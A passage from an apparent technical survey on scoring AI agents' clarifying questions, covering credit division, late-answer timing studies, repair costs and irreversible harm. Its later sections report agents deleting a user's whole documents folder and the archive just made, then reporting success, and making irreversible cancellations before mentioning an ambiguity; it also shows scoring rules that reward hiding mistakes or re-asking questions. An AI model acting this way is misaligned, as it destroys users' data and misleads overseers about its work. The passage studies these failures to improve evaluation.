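Now suppose the user has specified net revenue, so only the quarter is unclear. The agent asks whether the user means the fiscal or the calendar quarter, and then asks which month the quarter starts in. Either answer would identify the quarter, so the first raises the chance of a correct report from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing.

An annotator who reads only the original request would probably approve of both questions. If the evaluator values each question separately from that request, each gets 0.5, for a total of 1, but the real gain is 0.5. To avoid counting that gain twice, the evaluator has to add the earlier answer to the history before valuing the question about the month.

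Such mismatches are common. According to *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis*, the values of separate pieces of information don't in general sum to the value of having them all, and for a large share of decisions the sum isn't close. One task can contain both kinds of dependence. In Tang and colleagues' ride-planning task, the other facts were substitutes for one vehicle's return time and complements to the limit on ride length.

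Asking again can be sensible if the user may have answered wrongly. Suppose each reply about the quarter is correct 80% of the time, independently. After one reply, the agent is right with probability 0.8. If a second reply agrees with the first, the agent keeps its choice, and if it disagrees, the agent has to guess between the two, so its overall chance of being right is still 0.8. A third reply can break the tie, which raises the chance to 0.896. The second and third replies are complements although all three concern the same fact. A one-step agent never asks a second time, because the second reply alone doesn't improve its chance of being right.

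Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, address this difficulty for long series of weak evidence. Calculating the value of a series exactly means following every branch of possible answers, which soon becomes impossible, so they estimate it with Monte Carlo methods, which sample branches at random. An evaluator could estimate the value of a series of questions in a similar way, provided the simulated user gives wrong answers about as often as real users do.

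### Three ways to divide the credit

After an episode, an evaluator may want to divide the total gain among the questions that produced it. One method credits each question, in the order asked, with how much its answer improved the result over what the earlier answers had achieved. These credits always add up to the total gain, because each improvement is measured from the result of the previous one.

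Another method removes one question at a time and measures how much worse the result becomes. For the quarterly report, removing either answer reduces the chance of success from 1 to 0.5, so each question gets 0.5 credit. The credits add up to 1, although the questions raised the chance of success by only 0.75, because the method double-counts the benefit of having both answers.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, averages over all possible orders. For $n$ questions in a set $N$, question $i$ gets

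$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[W(S\cup\{i\})-W(S)\big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of questions in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the questions in $S$ come before $i$. In half of the orders for the quarterly report, the quarter question comes first and adds 0.25, and in the other half it comes second and adds 0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.375, and so is that of the revenue question.

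The table compares these methods with scoring each question by itself from the original request. All figures are before costs.

| Method | Quarter and revenue | Total | Same fact asked in two ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question by itself | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| In the order asked | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| By removing one question | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
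| Shapley value | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Actual gain | | 0.75 | | 0.5 |

Scoring each question by itself gives complements too little credit and substitutes too much. Scoring each question by the value lost when it is removed does the reverse. Only the order-based credits and the Shapley values add up to the actual gain in both cases. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the Shapley method credits the quarter and revenue questions with 0.075 each, so neither appears to be a mistake.

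The Shapley value also has an advantage when a task has more than two gaps. If an agent needs four answers to succeed and can't guess any of them, the Shapley value gives each question a quarter of the credit. Credit by order gives it all to the last question, while removal gives full credit to each question, for a total of four times the gain. Trinh and colleagues' training reward for the share of gaps discovered matches the Shapley division in such a task, although they didn't derive it from the Shapley value.

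But a fair share of the credit doesn't show whether the agent should have asked. Suppose both facts are missing again, and the agent asks about the quarter, asks about the quarter in other words, and then asks about revenue. After subtracting 0.1 for each question, the credits are:

| Question | In the order asked | By removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.067 |
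| Quarter, in other words | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.067 |
| Revenue | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.317 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The agent scores 0.7, which is 0.45 more than if it had asked no questions. Without the reworded question, it would have scored 0.8. The Shapley value still gives that question a credit of 0.067, because it splits the benefit equally between the two versions. An agent trained on this credit would have an incentive to ask the same question again in different words.

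Removal exposes the waste, but it also makes the original quarter question look useless. Removing both questions because both scored negative would reduce the agent's score to 0.4, so an evaluator should remove one and recalculate before removing another. Credit by order gives the most sensible figures here, but it penalized the quarter question when each question deducted 0.3 from the score. To judge decisions, an evaluator should therefore compare the best continuation after asking with the best continuation after acting, as in the calculation that gave a margin of 0.15, and keep the Shapley value for dividing up the result.

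All of these methods need an estimate of what the agent achieves with fewer answers. The Shapley value requires one for every combination of questions, which means four estimates for two questions, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. If each estimate takes 50 runs, five questions require 1,600 runs. For longer episodes, the evaluator can sample question orders at random, but this divides the credit less exactly. Some combinations also make little sense, since an agent can't ask "And which month does that start in?" without first asking about the quarter.

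### When one step is enough

Looking one step ahead works much better if answers can only lose value as the agent learns more. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, made this precise for any process that picks items one at a time and sees the outcome of each pick before the next. Let $\Delta(q\mid h)$ be the expected benefit of question $q$ after history $h$. The problem is *adaptive submodular* if

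$$\Delta(q\mid h)\ge\Delta(q\mid h')$$

whenever $h'$ contains everything in $h$ and possibly more. The condition has to hold for every history the agent might reach, including those with surprising answers.

If it is also true that no answer has a negative expected benefit, an agent that always asks the most valuable next question gets at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan achieves with the same number of questions. If it can ask twice as many questions as that plan, the guarantee rises to $1-1/e^2$, or about 86%. Golovin and Krause also show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can guarantee more than 63% in general.

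The guarantee applies to the score before the evaluator subtracts a penalty for each question. After the subtraction, an agent that meets the guarantee can still score far below the best plan. Suppose the best plan achieves 1 with three questions, each with a penalty of 0.2, for a net score of 0.4. An agent that achieves 0.65 with three questions meets the guarantee, but its net score is only 0.05.

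Under this condition, the one-step rule may choose the wrong question, but it won't stop too early. If no single question is worth asking now, and answers can only lose value as others come in, then no series of questions is worth asking either.

This reasoning fails at its first step when questions are complements. Golovin and Krause illustrate the problem with a treasure hunt in which groups of clues jointly encode the location, so a single clue reveals almost nothing. They prove that without adaptive submodularity, no fast method can guarantee a reasonable share of the best plan's value in every case. Chen and Waggoner reach a similar result for complements, even when each piece of information is an independent coin flip. Krause and Guestrin show that choosing the best set of observations can be extremely hard even when the facts depend on one another in fairly simple ways.

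These results describe how the difficulty grows with the number of possible questions. Many tests of clarifying questions are small enough to avoid that difficulty. In a HiL-Bench task, an evaluator with the answers has only 8 to 32 combinations of gaps to consider, and some of the requests in LHAW lack just two details. An agent at work has a harder job because it doesn't know in advance how many gaps there are.

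The agent can sometimes choose its questions by a different measure that does have diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause show that the total probability of the possibilities ruled out is such a measure. For the quarterly report, the first answer rules out two of the four equally likely intents, and the second rules out one more. The benefits by this measure are 0.5 and then 0.25, although the chance of a correct report rises by 0.25 and then by 0.5. In the animal game, an agent that uses this measure splits the remaining animals as evenly as it can, which is close to the best strategy.

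Such a measure helps the agent decide what to ask, but not whether the answer is worth the user's time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to information gain, a related measure of how much an answer reduces uncertainty. A question about page layout may settle something the agent was unsure of without improving the report in any way the user cares about. The agent could use one of these measures to choose and order its questions, then compare the value of the whole series with the time the user would spend answering it.

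Golovin and Krause's theory also assumes that picking an item doesn't change the facts still to be discovered. Clarifying questions fit this assumption as long as the agent only asks, because asking about the quarter doesn't change the user's intent. But an agent also works between questions. If it sends the report before asking about revenue, the answer is still true but can no longer prevent the mistake.

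## Missed and late questions, and whether the error can be repaired

To score a late question, an evaluator has to know how quickly the value of an answer falls as the run goes on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tries to measure this directly. It opens with an example of an agent that spends 30 actions on the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters.

### Delivering the answer on schedule

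The researchers, at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, took 84 incomplete requests from LHAW: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. They removed the agents' means of asking and supplied the missing fact themselves, in a message from the user that typically began "By the way". This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs one. Each agent attempted each request three times under each of seven conditions: with the complete request, with the incomplete request and no answer, and with the incomplete request and an answer that arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. There were 6,048 runs in total.

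GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three sets of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas. All four date from late 2025, and newer models may be better at changing course.

The percentages are shares of the average length of the model's runs with the complete request. If those runs average 20 actions, the 10% answer arrives at the second action. If they average six, the 10% and 30% answers both arrive at the first. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took a single action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment. The researchers kept these tasks in the results, which understates how much timing matters on that benchmark.

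### How much of the loss a late answer recovers

Let $S(t)$ be the success rate when the answer arrives at time $t$, $S_{\text{full}}$ the rate with the complete request and $S_{\text{none}}$ the rate with no answer at all. The recovered share is

$$\rho(t)=\frac{S(t)-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

A share of 1 means that the late answer was as good as knowing from the start, and 0 means that it might as well not have come. A negative share means that agents did worse with the answer than without it. The researchers measure success by pass@3, so a late answer counts as effective on a task even if it rescues only one attempt in three. Their published success rates give these shares:

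| Missing information | Pairs of request and model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
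| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 1.85 | 1.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The table leaves out five combinations. In three, agents did no better with the complete request than with the incomplete one, so there was no loss to recover. A fourth had only five pairs. In the fifth (goals on TheAgentCompany), the complete request raised success by only 8 percentage points.

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal at the start recovered nearly all of the loss, and one that learned it halfway through recovered a tenth. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through still recovered about two thirds. Part of that difference comes from the single-action tasks. Another likely reason is that a coding agent can rewrite a file at any time before submitting it.

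The samples are small. With 18 pairs, the agents passed 14 when the goal arrived at 10%, nine at 30%, eight at 50% and seven at both 70% and 90%. One pair changes the recovered share by 0.14, so the decline after 30% amounts to two pairs. The drop from 14 to nine is only about 1.8 standard errors if the pairs are independent, and they aren't quite, because several models attempted the same request. The three rows for TheAgentCompany add up to 130 pairs, but 30 requests and three models make only 90, so some pairs seem to be counted more than once. Shares above 1 are probably noise too, although the researchers suggest that a separate message may also be easier to notice than the same fact inside a long request.

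### Which conclusions hold

The researchers conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The goal claim fits MCP-Atlas but not SWE-Bench Pro. The input claim doesn't fit even MCP-Atlas, where an answer 30% of the way through the run recovered 0.13 of the loss for inputs and 0.25 for goals. The input curve looks flatter mainly because it starts lower.

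They also claim that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Of the 22 success rates for answers at the 70% and 90% points, including the combinations left out of the table, 12 are above the no-answer rate, four equal it and six are below. For MCP-Atlas goals, the shortfall is 7 of 18 pairs against what appears to be 8 of 20, since the no-answer comparison includes a few extra pairs. Among rows with more than five pairs, the largest shortfall is 0.25 against 0.33, less than one standard error.

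A late answer can be worse than none. On one task from TheAgentCompany, agents learned halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands. They rescaled what they had already written, sometimes introducing rounding errors, and scored lower than agents that were never told the rule. But the results don't support this as a general pattern.

The researchers tested whether there is a point after which answers stop helping. They found a statistically significant benefit only for outcome-critical requests with a missing goal or constraint, and only up to 30% of the run. With samples this small, the lack of a significant result at 50% doesn't mean that answers had become useless by then.

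Their last argument is that timing effects belong to the task rather than the model, because the models' results on TheAgentCompany correlate strongly (0.78 to 0.87). But they correlated success rates, not how much those rates change with the timing of the answer. If every model passes the easy tasks and fails the hard ones no matter when the answer arrives, the correlation will be high even though timing has no effect.

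### Commitment

To explain why late answers lose value, the researchers propose a bound. Let $C(t)$, the agent's *commitment*, be the fraction of its actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing fact. Then

$$\text{VoI}(t)\le \text{VoI}(0)\,\big(1-C(t)\big)$$

Dividing both sides by $\text{VoI}(0)$ shows that the recovered share can't exceed $1-C(t)$. Commitment is expected to grow quickly for goals, which shape everything the agent does, and slowly for inputs, which affect only some steps.

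The bound assumes that an agent can't undo its actions and that the recoverable value shrinks in proportion to those actions. The first assumption is false for much office work, including the spreadsheet task, where agents discarded a few actions and started again. The definition of the committed fraction is also a problem. If every action depends on the goal, the fraction is 1 after the first action and an answer should be worthless from then on, yet an answer 10% of the way through the run recovered 0.95 of the loss. It makes more sense to count committed actions as a fraction of the whole run. If every action depends on the goal, an answer at 90% could then recover at most 0.10 of the loss, but on SWE-Bench Pro it recovered 0.68.

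The idea behind the bound still holds if commitment means work that the agent can't redo. The agent may then take 30 actions on a table without committing to anything, but may commit completely by sending one email.

### Wasted work and the moment of asking

Late answers also waste work. The researchers counted the actions agents took before the answer and did not take in runs with the complete request. On TheAgentCompany, these made up 0% of the actions before the answer when it came 10% of the way through the run, 9.6% at 30% and 21.7% at 90%. In a run of 40 actions, that is about one wasted action at 30% and eight at 90%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

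On MCP-Atlas, the figure was already 38.4% at 10%, when the agent had usually taken only one or two actions, and it reached 52.9% at 90%. Some of this is ordinary variation, since even two runs with the complete request would differ, and some is useful exploration, such as looking through a database to find the right table. The researchers therefore call the measure an upper bound on waste.

In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could ask questions on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The instructions for all three said that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

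The researchers conclude that no model asks within the best window for any kind of information, but they also report that GPT-5.2's average falls within the window for inputs. The early window for goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where answers about goals had no clear effect at any time. Sonnet succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking earlier and more often didn't by itself lead to better results.

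Newer models still ask rarely. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%, even though users left out requirements most often on these tasks. When a question concerned a missing requirement, the agent eventually met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%). Agents working from the original request met the same requirements 61% of the time. These figures don't show when in the run the agents asked.

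In its shopping-style website tasks, *EgoUseBench* (2026) records whether the agent asked before it first selected an item. This is more useful for judging whether an error can be repaired than the percentage of the run completed before the question. An agent that browses for most of its run and then asks before choosing has asked late, but it hasn't yet committed to anything.

Waiting can also be the right decision. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models shared human attention and lets an agent keep searching for a missing requirement instead of asking. After a failed search, the next one is no more likely to succeed, and is often less likely to. A score that penalizes every delay would penalize an agent that searches twice and then asks, even though that may be sensible behavior.

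### Full penalty, no penalty, or the cost of repair

Suppose the user has specified net revenue, so only the quarter is unclear, and the agent builds its table without asking which quarter to use. It has an even chance of choosing the right one. If it has chosen wrongly and asks before sending the report, it rebuilds the table, and the extra wait subtracts 0.05 from the score. If it asks only after emailing the report to investors, it has to send a correction. The correction also subtracts 0.05, but it recovers only 0.3 of the report's value because people have already read the wrong figures.

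An evaluator can treat the missed question in three ways. A full penalty counts the error as if the agent had never repaired it. With no penalty, the evaluator checks only the latest version of the report. The third way is to subtract the cost of the repair and any damage that remains. For episodes in which the agent first chose the wrong quarter, and with the usual 0.1 for the question, the scores are:

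| When the agent asks | Full penalty | No penalty | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending, then rebuilds the table | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| After sending, then emails a correction | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full penalty gives the agent a reason to hide its mistakes. Once it has built the wrong table, it scores 0 if it says nothing and −0.10 if it asks and fixes the table. A reference label has the same weakness if it counts the missed question as an error and gives no credit for what the agent does afterwards.

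Without a penalty for lateness, the agent scores 0.90 whether it asks at the start or later, so it has no reason to ask early. The evaluator also treats the two repairs as equal because the report in the user's folder is correct in both cases. A check of the final files can't detect an email that the agent should never have sent. Scoring that accounts for how hard each error is to repair ranks the agents in the order most users would choose.

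The three rules fit one formula. If $L$ is the loss when an error stands, $\rho$ the share of it that the agent can still recover and $k$ the cost of the repair, then

$$\text{penalty}=(1-\rho)L+k$$

A full penalty assumes that $\rho$ and $k$ are both 0, and no penalty assumes that $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 0. For the table, $\rho$ is 1 and the penalty is 0.05. For the email, the penalty is $0.7+0.05=0.75$.

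A late question is worth asking only if the success it recovers exceeds the burden of the question plus the expected burden of the repair. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal raised the success rate by 0.10 at 30% of the run and by 0.04 at 50%. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the gain at 30% only equals the penalty, before counting any repair. At 50%, asking is worse than not asking, even though the answer helps.

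### Finding out what an agent can repair

The difficult quantity is $\rho$, because it depends on the agent, on the environment and on whether anyone points out the error. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and office software. The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps, but the slowest took 78. Small models seem to do much worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use.

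Agents finished the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired only some and 20.6% where they repaired none. Runs with partial repair had at least two errors, so they were probably harder. Even so, an evaluator who gives credit for each repaired error will often reward repairs in runs that still failed.

Many of the errors in Duan and colleagues' data leave visible signs. In one example, the agent types its departure city into the browser's address bar and notices on the next step. But if an agent doesn't ask which quarter the user wants and guesses wrong, nothing in the resulting table shows the mistake. An agent is therefore likely to be worse at recovering from a missed question than at fixing its own slips.

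In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which an error gets locked in and can no longer be repaired. They took failed runs of a travel-planning agent, kept the first steps and had another model continue from there. They placed the lock-in at the last point from which the continuation could still succeed. Of the 20 cases they could label, 14 were locked in midway, four at the first step and two at the last. The method is imprecise, since a single continuation agreed with the majority result to within one step only 63% of the time.

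"Locked in" here means only that a model without new information didn't correct the error. A travel plan is a document that the agent can always rewrite. On shopping tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 got 55.8% right when it checked its own work by the *PIVOT* method. When an automatic checker listed the requirements the model had missed, without explaining how to meet them, the model got 98.3% right. It could repair most of its errors, but it needed the checker to point them out.

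An evaluator can measure repair directly by recreating a mistake and observing what the agent does next. *PivotOPD* (2026) did this for 72 mistakes in a simulated household. It replayed each run up to and including the mistake, let the agent continue from there eight times, and recorded how often the agent completed the task and how many turns it needed. For a missed question, the evaluator would also supply the answer at that point.

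The number of turns matters because a repair can be possible but slow. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) follows web agents after the user alters the request and plots the share that succeed within a given number of further actions. When the user dropped a requirement, many agents that never received the update still satisfied the final request, and receiving it mainly helped agents finish sooner.

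The environment limits which errors an agent can repair. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its working environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier state and keep what it has learned. This would make the wrong table very easy to repair, but it wouldn't undo the email, which has left the environment that the system controls.

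### How mistakes add up over a run

A result from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, shows how much repair matters over a long run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a run of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total expected cost of the learner and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert. If the learner chooses differently from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, then

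$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other arises because that mistake can lead the learner into situations it has never seen, where it may go wrong at every remaining step.

The second bound measures $\epsilon$ in the situations that the learner itself encounters. It also uses a number $u$, the most that a single wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

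$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than the first.

In a run of 50 steps with a 2% chance of error at each, the agent loses at most two steps on average if each error spoils two steps, and about 19 if the first error spoils everything after it. The first bound allows for a loss of all 50 because it covers the worst case.

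The first bound also applies to tests on frozen histories, so an agent that matches 98% of the labels may still do much worse in its own runs. To address this in training, Ross and colleagues let the learner run, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add the expert's answers to the training data.

Their proof also contains an exact equation that is more useful for scoring than either bound:

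$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[Q^*_t(s,\pi)-Q^*_t(s,\pi^*)\big]$$

Here $Q^*_t(s,\pi)$ is the expected cost if the agent makes the choice in situation $s$ and the expert makes all the later ones. Each term is the loss from one choice, assuming the best possible repair follows, and the terms add up to the agent's total loss.

For the quarterly report, let the expert be an agent that doesn't know the quarter but always asks when asking is best. Averaged over right and wrong first guesses, the score is 0.9 if the agent asks before building the table, 0.875 if it asks before sending the report, 0.525 if it asks after sending and 0.5 if it never asks. An agent that never asks misses three opportunities:

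| Missed opportunity | Best average score if it asks now | Best average score if it doesn't | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building the table | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| Before sending the report | 0.875 | 0.525 | 0.350 |
| After sending the report | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.025 |

The losses add up to 0.4, the difference between asking at the start and never asking. The omission before the email accounts for seven eighths of that total. If the evaluator had instead labelled all three moments "ask" and counted mismatches, each omission would have counted equally. Scoring each decision by its loss agrees with the score for the whole run, provided the evaluator can estimate how well the best continuation would do.

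The bound with $u$ is much cruder because it uses the worst mistake in any situation the agent might reach. A single button that sends an email makes $u$ large for the whole run, even if the agent nearly always asks before pressing it.

### Harm that nobody can repair

Agents don't reliably stop to ask before irreversible actions. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking for confirmation, deleted the archive it had just made and reported success. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes cases in which an agent makes an irreversible cancellation even though a second record also matches the request. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it had acted, but only in its final message, after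 the cancellation. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent told the user about the ambiguity would count these messages as successes.

For harm of this kind, adding up costs can give the wrong picture. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a product instead. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as larger disasters. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened so far. The probability that it gets through the whole run is

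$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

An agent that is 99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. To reach 95%, it would need to be about 99.95% safe at each step. An agent with a higher average safety per step can still be less likely to finish. For example, one that is perfectly safe on 99 steps but has a 10% chance of getting through the last averages 99.1%, but completes only one run in ten.

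In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. They measure the agent's *regret*, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and look for an agent whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. The possible situations may fall into many separate regions, each with its own safe action, where a question about one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks on a shrinking fraction of its steps will then have to guess in most regions. Each guess carries only a small risk, but over a long run catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even if the mentor would never cause one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites this work as proof that agents must keep asking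 at a constant rate or risk catastrophe, but omits the second half of the result.

An agent can also ask less and less often if certain conditions hold. An action that is safe in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar ones. The mentor has to follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, and for some such classes the situations mustn't concentrate too heavily on a few special cases. The agent then asks at random moments to learn the mentor's rule, and also whenever a situation is too different from any in which the mentor has approved the action the agent is about to take. This keeps both the number of its mistakes and the harm they cause low. The guarantee is only that the agent learns to be about as safe as the mentor.

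The guarantee also improves slowly with the number of steps, $T$. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps with $n=1$ are questions on 10% of steps and a regret of about 0.01. With $n=10$, they are questions on 72% of steps and a regret of about 0.5. An office agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the result doesn't give a practical rate of asking.

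The product suits harm that can happen only once, such as deleting the sole copy of the accounts. Wrong emails are different because an agent can send several, and each does its own damage. Plaut and colleagues prove that the same method also keeps the sum of these losses small, and a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), interprets that sum as the total irreversible damage. An evaluator can therefore report the chance of a run without catastrophe separately from the average damage from lesser mistakes.

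One condition is that the mentor's action depends only on what the agent can observe, so that a lesson from one situation carries over to the next. This condition fails for many clarifying questions, because two users can send exactly the same request for a quarterly report and mean different quarters. However many users the agent has served, it can't learn from their answers which quarter the next one means, so it has to ask again before sending anything it can't take back.

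## Estimating one question's contribution from completed runs

A completed run shows what happened after the agent asked or after it acted without asking, but not both. If the agent asked which quarter the report should cover and then delivered a correct report, it might have guessed the quarter correctly anyway. To estimate what the question contributed, an evaluator has to find out how the run would have gone without it.

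### Playing out both choices

The direct method is to go back to the decision point. The evaluator restores the files, databases and conversation as they stood then, and lets the agent continue to the end many times. Each continuation is called a *rollout*. In half of the rollouts the evaluator forces the agent to ask, in the other half to act, and afterwards the agent is free to do what it likes. With $n$ rollouts for each choice, the estimated contribution is the difference between the average final utilities:

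$$\hat D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j^{\text{ask}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j^{\text{act}}$$

This estimate needs no further corrections because $R$ already includes the value of the result and the burden on the user. *Agents' Last Doubt* branches the same way but runs each option only once.

A question's contribution depends on how the agent continues. The table shows the contribution of asking about the quarter at the start of the quarterly report, for three agents that behave differently afterwards.

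| What the agent does later | Penalty of 0.1 per question | Penalty of 0.3 per question |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing more | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 |
| Always asks about revenue | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Asks about revenue, and about the quarter if it hasn't yet | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |

At the higher penalty, the same question is a mistake for one agent and worth asking for another. An evaluator judging whether this agent decided well, given its habits, should let it continue after the forced choice. For a reference label that also applies to other agents, the evaluator should have a stronger agent take over at that point, because otherwise a good question gets a low score when the original agent uses the answer badly. The zeros in the last row measure only the effect of postponing the question. To measure the value of the answer itself,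 the evaluator has to forbid the question for the rest of the "act" rollouts.

As with repeated whole runs, the evaluator has to vary the simulated user's hidden wishes between rollouts. Each new draw must fit the conversation so far, and using the same draw in both branches reduces the number of rollouts needed. Suppose the agent always guesses the calendar quarter and gross revenue. Asking about the quarter then changes the result only for users who want the fiscal quarter and gross revenue, which is one draw in four. The difference in results between the two branches has a variance of 0.1875 when they share a draw, compared with 0.4375 when the evaluator draws separately for each, so sharing draws takes 43% as many rollouts for the same precision.

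Estimating one question's contribution still takes many rollouts. When each branch succeeds about half of the time, 200 rollouts per branch give the difference in success rates a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/200+0.25/200}=0.05$, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.1 at two standard errors. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take 5,000 rollouts per branch. For a run with 20 decision points and two branches at each, even 200 rollouts per branch add up to 8,000, or about 1,300 hours of agent time if each lasts ten minutes.

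Researchers already score steps in mathematical reasoning by sampling continuations, which is simpler there because there are no files or users to restore. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* names Math-Shepherd and VinePPO as examples. For agents that talk to users, several training methods published in 2026 estimate each question's contribution from the completed run, without extra rollouts.

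### Deleting the user's reply

CIGAsk, the training method that *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* proposes, needs the correct final answer $y^*$ and a fixed reference model that doesn't change during training. The reference model reads the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and the method records how probable the model finds the correct answer. Then the method deletes the reply, leaves the question in place and records the probability again. The question's credit is the difference between the logarithms:

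$$\text{IG}_t=\ln P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h_{t+1})-\ln P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h_{t+1}\setminus u_t)$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the history that ends with the reply, and $h_{t+1}\setminus u_t$ is the same history without it.

In the quarterly report example, each answer doubles the probability of the right report, so each question gets a credit of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, although their effects on success are 0.25 and 0.5. The order of the questions makes no difference here because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The method gives equal credit to two answers that the agent needs, much as the Shapley division does, but takes only two readings per question. If the agent asks about the quarter again, the new reply gets a credit of 0 because the reference model can still read the old one.

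This calculation compares having a reply with not having it. It doesn't compare asking with acting, since the agent might have found the fact in a file if it hadn't asked. It also gives no signal for a run without questions. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of each run, based on a label that marks the request as ambiguous or clear:

$$\text{bonus}=\begin{cases}+0.3 & \text{ambiguous, and the agent asked}\\ -0.3 & \text{ambiguous, and it didn't ask}\\ -0.3 & \text{clear, and the agent asked}\\ 0 & \text{clear, and it didn't ask}\end{cases}$$

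The rest of the reward is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, scored from 0 to 1. The method limits each $\text{IG}_t$ to the range −0.5 to 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so each useful question about the report would earn 0.21.

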